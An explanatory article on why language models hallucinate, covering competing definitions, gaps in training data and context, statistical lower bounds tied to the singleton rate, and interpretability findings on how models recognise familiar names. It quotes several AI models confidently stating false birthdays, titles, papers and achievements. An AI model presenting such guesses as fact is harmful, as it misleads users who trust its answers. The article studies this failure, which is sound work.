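# Why generative models hallucinate when data is missing, and how to document hallucination triggers

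## What hallucination is, and how a needed fact can be missing

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text in answer to almost any request. Some of that text is false but reads just like the rest, and researchers call such false statements hallucinations. Many hallucinations happen when someone asks for a fact that the model cannot access.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The prompt asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and requested a day and month only "if you know". In three attempts in May 2025, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January instead of saying it didn't know. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. When asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and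 Meta's Llama each gave a different wrong title, a different university and a different wrong year. None of them searched the web.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step looks up facts, so the model generates a person's birthday the same way it generates the grammar of the sentence around it.

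The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts that text well. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but has not learned to act as an assistant. Developers teach it to do that in post-training, where they often also try to make it hallucinate less.

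A trained model can draw on its parameters and its context. The parameters hold the facts and patterns the model retained from its training data, which ends at a cutoff date. The context is everything the model is given when it answers, including the question, instructions, attached files and search results. Many products fetch documents and add them to the context before the model answers, which is called retrieval. A fact can be missing from the parameters but present in the context, or the reverse.

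Calibration describes how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Base models are often well calibrated, and post-training can make them less so. A well-calibrated model can still give wrong answers. A model with no information about a birthday would be perfectly calibrated if it gave all 365 dates equal probability, but a date drawn from that distribution would be wrong 364 times in 365.

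### Competing definitions

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. This definition is close to what users care about, since someone given a wrong birthday has little interest in where it came from. But applying the definition requires a judge who knows the truth.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta, aims to avoid depending on such a judge. It defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the context, and uses "factuality" for whether output is true in the world. It separates the two partly because their remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline when it lacks an answer (abstention) prevents hallucinations but adds no knowledge, while retrieval adds knowledge. In theoretical work, *Innovation* (2026) adopts a framework with a strict version of this idea. Under that framework, a model that learned only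 from Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, whether or not the statement is true.

This approach is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around the problem by assuming that the training data included Wikipedia, and by asking about invented things when they need a fact that it did not contain. The choice matters less for Kalai and colleagues' mathematics, because they assume that the training text has no errors, and a false statement cannot be grounded in such text.

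NIST, the US government's standards agency, uses the term "confabulation" rather than "hallucination" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The term covers false content that a system presents with confidence, and also output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output in the same context. This definition is broader than either one above.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact without support. An answer is unsupported if nothing available to the model establishes it, even if it is true.

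Papers also divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, but they define these terms differently. In summarisation research, where the distinction began, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source document and an extrinsic one adds something that can't be verified from the document. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that the addition can still be accurate. Bang and colleagues redefine "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the training data, while Kalai and colleagues use it for contradicting either the training data or external reality. Other papers prefer to distinguish factuality from faithfulness. This overlaps with the older distinction, which *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes as a sign that the field is still settling its categories. Comparing two published hallucination rates therefore requires checking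 which definition each one uses.

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object to the word "hallucination" because in psychiatry it means a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the production of wrong details that the speaker does not recognise as wrong. They grant that fewer people know this word, and that any term taken from human psychology risks making software sound as if it has a human mind. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree about text models, because patients who confabulate fill gaps in memory with plausible material, much as a model does when training data is lacking. They add that the resemblance is only in behaviour, because a language model has no memory of past experiences to lose.

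NIST notes the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines. "Confabulation" seems open to much the same complaint. "Confabulation" probably describes gap-filling better, but Liu, Gangal and colleagues are likely right in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) that "hallucination" is now too entrenched to replace.

### Cases where the definitions disagree

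If DeepSeek-V3 had happened to output Kalai's real birthday, the answer would have been true and so not a plausible falsehood, but the model would have had no more basis for it than for 1 January. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts correct answers without a proper evidential basis as "procedural hallucination", though "unsupported answer" seems a clearer term. An organisation that records only false answers will miss the requests on which its system guessed correctly, and the same requests may fail next time.

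An outdated fact is the reverse case, false but supported. Bang and colleagues describe a model with a September 2023 cutoff that names the Tokyo games as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place. They class this as a factuality failure, not a hallucination, because the answer matches the training data. *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce* does count a similar error as hallucination. In its example, a shop's chatbot tells a customer that an expired coupon still works because the merchant never removed the old rule from the chatbot's knowledge base.

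The same disagreement applies to errors copied from a bad source. The e-commerce paper gives the example of a phone with a 6.50-inch screen that the training data lists as 6.70 inches, and it counts the chatbot's repetition of the wrong figure as a hallucination. De Boer and colleagues would call this model "simply misinformed" and say it has not confabulated. The distinction may not matter to a customer who bought the wrong phone, but their usage is more helpful to whoever has to fix the problem, since the repair is to correct the data.

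Sometimes two sources conflict and the model has to follow one of them. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the document says the games were held and the model answers Paris, the answer is true but still an intrinsic hallucination. Liu and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and the model, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Summarisation researchers might call that reply a hallucination, while researchers who work on general question answering might not.

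They propose that settling such a case requires first specifying which source counts as true, what part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. They also allow a claim to be "unknown" as well as true or false, which covers statements that nobody can check. This does not resolve the disagreement about Holmes, but it shows what the disagreement is about.

Requested fiction, such as a short story about an imaginary bookstore, is easier to classify because it doesn't present its inventions as fact. Kalai and colleagues exempt it, and NIST notes that users may want non-factual content in images, audio and video.

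### Ways a needed fact can be missing

Bang and colleagues list unseen or limited knowledge as one source of hallucination. This covers several situations, only some of which a user can detect. Two further gaps arise in the context.

- The fact was never in the training data. In another example from the e-commerce paper, a shopper asks whether a sunscreen contains SPF50+, and the chatbot adds that it has an "exclusive nano-repair technology". The product has no such ingredient, and the training data lacked detailed information about what it does contain. The shopper cannot see this gap.

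- The fact occurred in the training data only once. Einstein's birthday appears many times in ordinary text, and large models seldom get it wrong. A less famous person's may appear in a single obituary. Kalai and colleagues build part of their theory on the share of training examples that state such one-off facts, the singleton rate. This gap is also invisible to the user.

- The fact is later than the training cutoff. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Wired magazine asked ChatGPT about it and got the reply "That didn't happen", an episode retold in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web. So why don't they?* This goes further than the outdated Olympics answer. Old text could support the statement that Maduro was president, but it could not support a denial of something that happened afterwards. A user who knows the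 cutoff date can see this gap coming.

- The thing asked about does not exist. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model that describes the unique collections of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore they made up. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, asked models about the "famous meeting" of pairs of people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Across their tests that called for a refusal, even the best of 14 models, a group that included GPT-4, answered 29% of the time. Those models are now old. A user can see this gap only by already knowing that the premise is false.

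- The fact should have been in the context and was not. Someone asks for a summary of a contract and forgets to attach it. A speech system can meet the same problem: de Boer and colleagues note that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription program, is more likely to output words nobody spoke when a recording contains no speech. The user can check whether a file was attached, though usually not whether the software cut part of it.

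- A tool failed. Suppose a shop's assistant queries the order database for a delivery date and the query times out. The context then holds the customer's question and an error message, or just the question. If the model gives a date anyway, the customer sees only the date. The failure is visible to the shop, provided it keeps logs.

A wrong answer alone is often not enough to identify the gap that produced it. DeepSeek-V3's training text may have contained Kalai's birthday once or not at all, and three wrong dates would be unsurprising in either case. Outsiders can seldom find out which is true because, as NIST notes, most developers do not disclose their specific data sources. Gaps in the context are easier to investigate, since an operator can look at what the model received, restore the missing file and ask again. A trigger is a condition of a particular request that, when changed, changes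 how often the model hallucinates, so a missing file is a good candidate.

Image systems can also fill in missing data incorrectly. Some medical scanners take fewer measurements to reduce patients' radiation exposure or scanning time, then use AI to reconstruct the rest. According to *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026), the software fills the gaps with averages learned from other scans, which can add anatomy the patient does not have or erase a real abnormality.

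### Hallucinations with other causes

Many hallucinations occur when no needed information is missing. Kalai and colleagues asked chatbots how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", a question that contains everything needed to answer it. The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3, and other chatbots gave numbers as high as 7. This is probably partly because the model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the error comes mainly from the model rather than its data.

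Models can also answer wrongly about things that were in their training text. Ravichander and colleagues broke about 150,000 model responses into individual claims and checked each against a reference source. For some of the false claims, they then searched large public collections of training text to see what the models might have learned from. When models named software packages that do not exist, the false names were often already in that text. Likewise, a base model trained on common misconceptions and conspiracy theories tends to repeat them. Models also gave the wrong universities for US senators even though the correct ones were often in the text. Missing data looks like the main explanation only in the remaining category, where neither the right nor the wrong fact turned up.

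A model can misuse its context in the same way. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations, but the summary says it exceeded them. Unusual wording can also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may answer incorrectly when asked which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead, because the question differs from the text they learned from.

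Adding documents would do little to fix the miscounted letters or the garbled summary, because the model already had the information it needed. More text of the same kind could even worsen the problem of non-existent software packages.

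## Why a model trained on true text still invents facts

A model would hallucinate even if every sentence in its training data were true. Any finite body of text leaves out most facts of some kinds, such as the birthdays of private people, but a model that imitates the text still learns to make statements of those kinds. Since 2024, researchers have worked out how often this should happen. Their main result relates a base model's hallucination rate to the share of its training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data.

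### Estimating what the data leaves out

The argument starts from Good-Turing estimation, a statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, 15 of which belong to species recorded only once. The method estimates a 15% chance that the next bird will belong to an unrecorded species.

We can see why by removing any one record from the notebook and checking whether the other 99 include its species. The species will be missing only for the 15 birds that were recorded once. So if we treat each of the 100 records in turn as the latest, 15 of them add a new species.

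If a species makes up a share q of all birds, the chance that it is missing from N records and then appears in the next one is q(1 − q)^N. The expected share of the N records that are lone sightings of that species is q(1 − q)^(N−1). Summed over all species, the two quantities differ by at most 1/N, however common or rare the species are. Chance variation in a real sample adds an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

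Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied this estimate to facts. One of their examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. The web holds many posts like this. Most facts of this kind appear in one place or nowhere, and no rule would let a reader work out what an unmentioned person had for lunch.

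1. The share of lunch posts whose fact occurs only once estimates how many future lunch posts will state a fact that the training data lacks. If it is half, about half of new posts will be new to the model.
2. A calibrated model has to give these unseen facts roughly the weight they have in real text. A model that produced only the lunches it had read about would predict new posts badly.
3. Nothing in the training data separates the unseen lunches that happened from those that did not.
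4. Far more lunches did not happen than did, so nearly all the weight that the model gives to unseen lunches falls on false ones.

A calibrated model would therefore hallucinate in about half of the lunch statements it generates. Kalai and Vempala's simplest formal version holds for at least 99% of possible training sets, where n is the number of training documents:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

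The third term is negligible for lunches but large for birthdays, because each true date has only 364 false alternatives. For birthdays it is 300/364, so the bound is useless unless more than about 82% of birthday statements are one-offs. The 2024 model also leaves out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know".

### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai, Vempala and colleagues removed these limits in 2025 by relating generation to the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. A model that generates only valid statements must in effect be able to do this, since it has to give valid candidates higher probability than invalid ones. Because of this link, machine learning's well-developed theory of when such yes-or-no judgements go wrong also applies to generated text.

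A set of plausible statements can be split into valid statements, V, and errors, E, with |V| and |E| denoting the number of statements in each. Statement x has probability p(x) in the source of the training text, which contains no errors, and the trained model generates x with probability p̂(x). The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

Any such model can serve as a judge. Half of the test statements come from the source of the training text, so the right verdict on them is "valid". The other half come from E, each error being equally likely, and the right verdict is "error". The judge accepts a statement if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The result is:

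err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ, measures miscalibration at the judge's threshold. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements the judge accepts and how often such statements occur in the source text.

The inequality follows from bounding the two shares that add up to twice err_iiv: the share of true text that the judge rejects and the share of errors that it accepts. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is no greater than the model's chance of generating an accepted error. The share of true text rejected is within δ of the model's chance of generating a rejected statement. A rejected statement is either an error, which counts towards err, or a valid statement with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Together, the rejected valid statements account for at most |V|/|E|.

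A small example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the only possible statements are the 365 candidate birthdays of one person, and the model has never seen the right one, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. Rejecting the true date makes the judge wrong on half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. Because the judge accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 0.99725, while the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 0.99726.

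Pretraining gives a reason to expect a small δ. It minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, which penalises a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. Suppose statements above the threshold make up 40% of true text but only 30% of what the model generates. Multiplying all their probabilities by a number slightly above one, then rescaling so that the total is again one, would lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to that multiplier has size δ, the difference between the two shares. If δ is not zero, this kind of adjustment can still lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make the adjustment should end up with a small δ.

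The inequality must hold for models that never err, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything or one that recites a random training example each time. The judge accepts everything the reciting model generates but rejects true text missing from the training data. δ therefore equals the share of true text that is missing, which cancels the bound. Both models predict new text badly, and cross-entropy training moves a model away from them.

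The inequality concerns the probabilities of whole statements, so it would hold for any system fitted to the distribution of text in this way, whatever order it wrote in. It does not depend on a model writing one word at a time, which people often blame for hallucinations on the theory that a model that starts a sentence such as "Adam Kalai was born on" then has to finish it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, presents the same inequality as its central theorem.

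### What the singleton rate predicts

The inequality yields a number only once something is known about err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues calculate it for what they call arbitrary facts. Each question has a fixed set of possible answers, and chance picks the correct one independently of every other question. The training data consists of N examples, each of which pairs a question with its correct answer or with "I don't know". A question is a singleton if exactly one example answers it, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%:

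err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. The numerator is 2 because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses the fact that if the training data never answers a question, the correct answer cannot have influenced the model. That answer can therefore be treated as if it were chosen at random after training. Whatever verdicts the model's judge gives on such a question, its expected error is one half. Unanswered questions thus contribute half their total probability to the judge's error, and doubling that contribution gives their total probability, which the singleton rate estimates.

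For birthdays, min|E| is 364 and the second term is about 0.005. With a singleton rate of 0.20, the result depends heavily on the number of examples.

| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on err, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | below zero, so no information |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |

At N = 100 million, the bound is therefore about 0.18 − δ. It first rises above zero at roughly 330,000 examples. Below that size the theorem is uninformative, because the proof allows generously for unlucky samples and so needs a large correction. A small data set still does not protect against hallucination.

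Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach. They describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data. On other questions it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source text does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N, where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. In the 100-million case that is about 0.20. So in this idealised world, the lowest error rate a perfectly calibrated model can reach is between 0.18 and 0.20.

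Both versions of the paper illustrate the theorem with an example in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The first 20%, the singleton rate, is easy to misread because it is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. Suppose 80 of 100 training examples give the birthdays of four celebrities, 20 times each, and the other 20 each give the birthday of a different unknown person. The singleton rate is 20%, but 20 of the 24 distinct birthday facts, or 83%, appear only once.

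The error rate also weights each question by how often it comes up in the source text, so questions about celebrities dominate it. Someone who asks a base model mainly about obscure people should expect a much higher error rate than the singleton rate suggests.

### Varying the singleton rate in practice

Outsiders can rarely measure the singleton rate in a commercial model, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built data sets in which they controlled it. ("Monofact" is Kalai and Vempala's word for a fact that appears once in the training data.) They repeated each fact a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very frequent and most are rare. By changing the shape of the distribution, they raised or lowered the singleton rate while keeping the number of training examples the same.

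Their first models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Such a model hallucinates by splicing records together, for instance by assigning one film's director to another. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A slope of one half is compatible with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. The 2025 theorem gives no information at 10,000 examples, so the pattern seems to extend well below the sample sizes that the proof covers.

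The theory also implies that worse calibration can mean fewer hallucinations. Miao and Kearns tested this by giving extra weight to some training examples without changing the singleton rate. In some of the bigram models, boosting 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved hallucination. Boosting every example had no effect, because the model's relative probabilities returned to their original values.

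They then fine-tuned four older models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with seven attributes such as birth date, college and employer. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower rates again went with less hallucination. In T5-Small, at a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for a specific attribute stayed about the same as before the repetition began. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly while hallucination stayed high.

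The 40% figure does not apply to GPT-2, whose architecture is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repeating facts late in GPT-2's training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating them at both stages did not reduce hallucination in any of the models. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start producing the repeated facts unprompted.

The experiments support the link between singletons and hallucination fairly well, at least for small models and tidy, artificial facts. The evidence for repetition as a remedy is much weaker. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper, so it is not a fully independent check on their theory.

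### How far the premises hold

The bound covers only facts that nobody could infer from other facts. Kalai and Vempala exclude "systematic facts", such as 572 < 120523, because a model can learn the rule behind them. Many facts fall between these two kinds. For example, a person's name is a clue to when and where they were born, but it isn't enough to infer the date.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows that under the 2024 assumptions a model has almost no chance of stating a truth that is not in its training data, which would rule out scientific discovery. The paper revises those assumptions so that some unseen statements belong to a "frontier", where the training data makes them plausible without settling whether they are true. If a frontier statement has a probability γ of being true, a model that generates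 such statements makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries per hallucination. That means one hallucination per discovery when γ is one half, and nine when γ is one in ten.

They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. The correct answers came from results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. In both fields and both model families tested, training sets with more singletons led to more correct discoveries. This complicates the advice to reduce hallucination by removing or diluting rare facts, since the same facts seem to help models make discoveries. The original bound still applies to birthdays, where there is little or nothing new to discover.

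The theorems assume error-free training data. This assumption is false but harmless, because the theorems give a minimum error rate, and Kalai and colleagues expect the mistakes in real training text to push the actual rate higher. The assumption also lets them show that clean data would not be enough to prevent errors. They argue that adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough either. The theorem already allows for any number of these examples, and a calibrated model learns to abstain as often as the text does, but not necessarily when it lacks the answer.

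The 2025 theorem assumes that each fact has a single wording, as when a prompt requires a date in a fixed format. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when a fact can be worded in many ways. Varied wording also makes the singleton rate harder to measure. A birthday given once as "4 March" and once as "the fourth of March" is one fact seen twice, but a program that compares strings would count two singletons. Developers also routinely delete duplicate documents before training, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton. Miao and Kearns question that practice based on their results, though they acknowledge that it is meant to help models generalise.

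More data may not lower the singleton rate, the share of items seen only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections with a few common items and many rare ones, this share stays about constant as the collection grows.

The calibration premise limits the theorem's scope the most. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. This evidence is indirect, because choosing between four letters differs from generating a statement, but it agrees with the mathematical reason for expecting a small δ. When post-training makes δ large, the bound can fall to zero. The theorem therefore predicts the behaviour of base models but sets no minimum error rate for the assistants people use.

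*Innovation* concludes that bad calibration prevents hallucination only if it stops a model from making new statements. The paper keeps the assumptions that true statements are rare and that nothing distinguishes the unseen true ones from the false ones. Suppose a model gives some probability to statements outside its training data. If it spreads that probability over many unseen statements, most of it goes to false ones. If it concentrates the probability on a few, it has no basis for choosing true ones. Either way, the model almost certainly hallucinates, and more training data alone does not help.

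The experiment that accompanies this proof is limited. It used simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. An output counted as a hallucination if a judge decided it could not be a review, which is closer to a test for gibberish than for falsehood.

### Errors about facts the data repeats

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. One court fined lawyers $5,000 over a filing that cited non-existent cases. Yet Kalai and Vempala's bound does not predict them. A published article tends to appear in many places, including other papers' bibliographies, its authors' web pages and several indexes. Few references are singletons, except perhaps those published in the past few days, so the missing share is small and the bound is close to zero. The same probably applies to the title of Kalai's dissertation, which three chatbots got wrong.

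When the bound is near zero, missing data doesn't force such errors, but they may still be common. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. A model may have more parameters than there are articles in the world, but those parameters also have to hold everything else it has learned. They note that limited capacity would justify letting a model consult a database when it answers, even one built entirely from its own training data. Such a database wouldn't help with facts missing from that data.

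The validity reduction is broader than the singleton theorem and covers some of these errors. If no model of a given design can accurately classify a certain kind of statement as valid or invalid, err_iiv is high however much data there is. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same words starting with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word. It can't distinguish the sentence that needs "her mind" from the one that needs "his mind", so it gets at least half of these completions wrong. Modern models complete both sentences easily, but they can have weaknesses of their own, as with the letters in "DEEPSEEK".

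Repetition does help in general. As with Einstein's birthday, language models rarely hallucinate about the capitals of countries, Kalai and colleagues observe.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) reaches a more sweeping conclusion by a different method, diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. Every language model is a computer program, and one can list all programs of a given kind and all possible inputs. One can then define the "truth" so that the correct answer to the first input differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once, and an extension of the argument makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

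*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the proof and applies it to every stage of a model's training, concluding that neither size nor better training can eliminate hallucination. The mathematics is sound, but the truth in this proof is a function constructed so that every model fails to match it. The proof doesn't show that the questions people ask resemble that function.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof but dispute its practical importance. A model can fail on infinitely many inputs that are very unlikely ever to come up, such as inputs longer than anyone will type. They prove that with enough good data and a suitable training method, the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes, even though the infinite set of failures remains. They argue that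 when a real model hallucinates, the cause is its data or its algorithm. This seems right as a reply to the diagonal argument, but it is less reassuring about birthdays. "Enough" data would have to include nearly all the birthdays that people ask about, and their result doesn't assume any structure in language that might reduce the amount of data needed.

Kalai and colleagues object on different grounds. They describe a system made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, does arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. In their summary on OpenAI's website, they write that hallucinations are not inevitable because language models can abstain when uncertain. Even Kalai and Vempala, whose paper has the word "must" in its title, state in the paper that their result does not make hallucination inevitable.

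The disagreement is over whether "I don't know" counts as an error. If it is an acceptable response to every input, the diagonal proof fails, because no definition of the truth can make a model that always abstains wrong. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) avoids this problem by defining "silence or refusal" as a failure to complete the task, using the example of a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. That is a reasonable definition of failure, but hallucination here means a false statement presented as fact, and a refusal is not one. Under this definition, Kalai and colleagues have the stronger argument.

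Their calculator and database achieve reliability by answering very few questions. Other theoretical work examines this trade-off between accuracy and breadth. In one common setting, an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language (here, a set of strings) and must produce new strings that belong to it. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows the algorithm to keep making mistakes forever but limits how often. Raising the permitted rate makes it possible to generate strictly more collections of languages, though some collections remain impossible whatever the rate. The setting is too abstract to yield an error rate for a chatbot, but it suggests that systems can achieve some breadth only by accepting some errors.

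A database can reliably return no answer when it lacks one because a failed lookup shows that the answer is missing. A language model has no such lookup, so to abstain only when it lacks a fact, it needs some internal signal of whether it has that fact, and training that does not penalise it for acting on the signal.

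## How a model recognises what it knows, and how that fails

Interpretability researchers, who study what a model computes between the question and the answer, have found that several models' internal states differ depending on whether the model can recall facts about the thing in question. Most of these differences track whether a name is familiar. Familiarity is a useful clue, but a name can be familiar to a model that lacks the fact asked about, and some hallucinations seem to start this way.

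### Features and interventions

As a model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers for each token. A single number rarely has a clear meaning because it responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second program to convert the numbers into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to appear with one concept, such as Texas or rhyming words. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature and then name it, so a label such as "known entity" is a human interpretation.

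A feature that is active whenever a model abstains might play no part in causing the abstention. To test this, researchers raise or lower the feature's activation while the model answers the same question, and see whether the answer changes.

### Abstaining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features and traced which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt.

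When they had the model continue the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". Pretraining encourages such a guess, since a sentence like this nearly always ends with a sport. When they asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could not find a sports figure of that name. Their tracing suggests how the chat version avoids the guess:

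1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. This seems to happen whatever the question is.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The word "sport" activates features that push the model towards naming a sport. With Batkin, the push towards an apology is stronger.
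4. The name "Michael Jordan" activates features specific to the basketball player, which in turn activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

On this account, the model never detects that a fact is missing. It abstains unless something familiar switches the abstention off.

Most of the interventions supported this account. When the researchers raised the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, it chose chess quite consistently. When they lowered the same features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

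In one intervention, raising the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question failed to make the model refuse. The researchers also had to push features well beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, which they take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

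### Knowing of someone and knowing a fact about them

The same study includes a hallucination that nobody induced. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

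With Batson, the "can't answer" features were active and none of the "known answer" features were. When the researchers raised the "known answer" features, the model hallucinated, and the effect grew as they raised them further. With Karpathy, the hallucination seems to have happened in three steps:

1. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features that Michael Jordan's had, though more weakly.
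2. Those features suppressed the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, so the model went on to answer.
3. The model then needed a title. It had no correct one to hand, but it did associate Karpathy with deep learning, and a famous paper from that field was a plausible guess.

An intervention supports the first two steps. When Lindsey and colleagues substantially lowered the activity of the "known" features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused to answer. The third step is their interpretation of the answer.

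The model had enough information to recognise Karpathy but not enough to name one of his papers. Recognising a name is often a fair sign that a model knows the basic facts about that person, because training data with a lot of text about someone usually includes those facts. Recognition misleads when the name appears often in the training data but the particular fact is rare or poorly retained. This might also explain some of the invented references that Kalai and Vempala's bound does not predict.

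In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured the gap between recognition and knowledge in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model. He asked each model about 42 famous Polish athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. He then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the groups using the model's internal state just before it answered.

The probe separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every size. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random example from one group above a random example from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe separated famous athletes from obscure ones equally well, so it was not merely detecting odd-looking names.

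The models' answers were much less reliable. Under a strict standard, the smallest model answered all five attempts correctly for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest for 19. When omissions and cut-off answers were allowed, those counts rose to 6 and 33. Small models often identified the athlete but added false achievements, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

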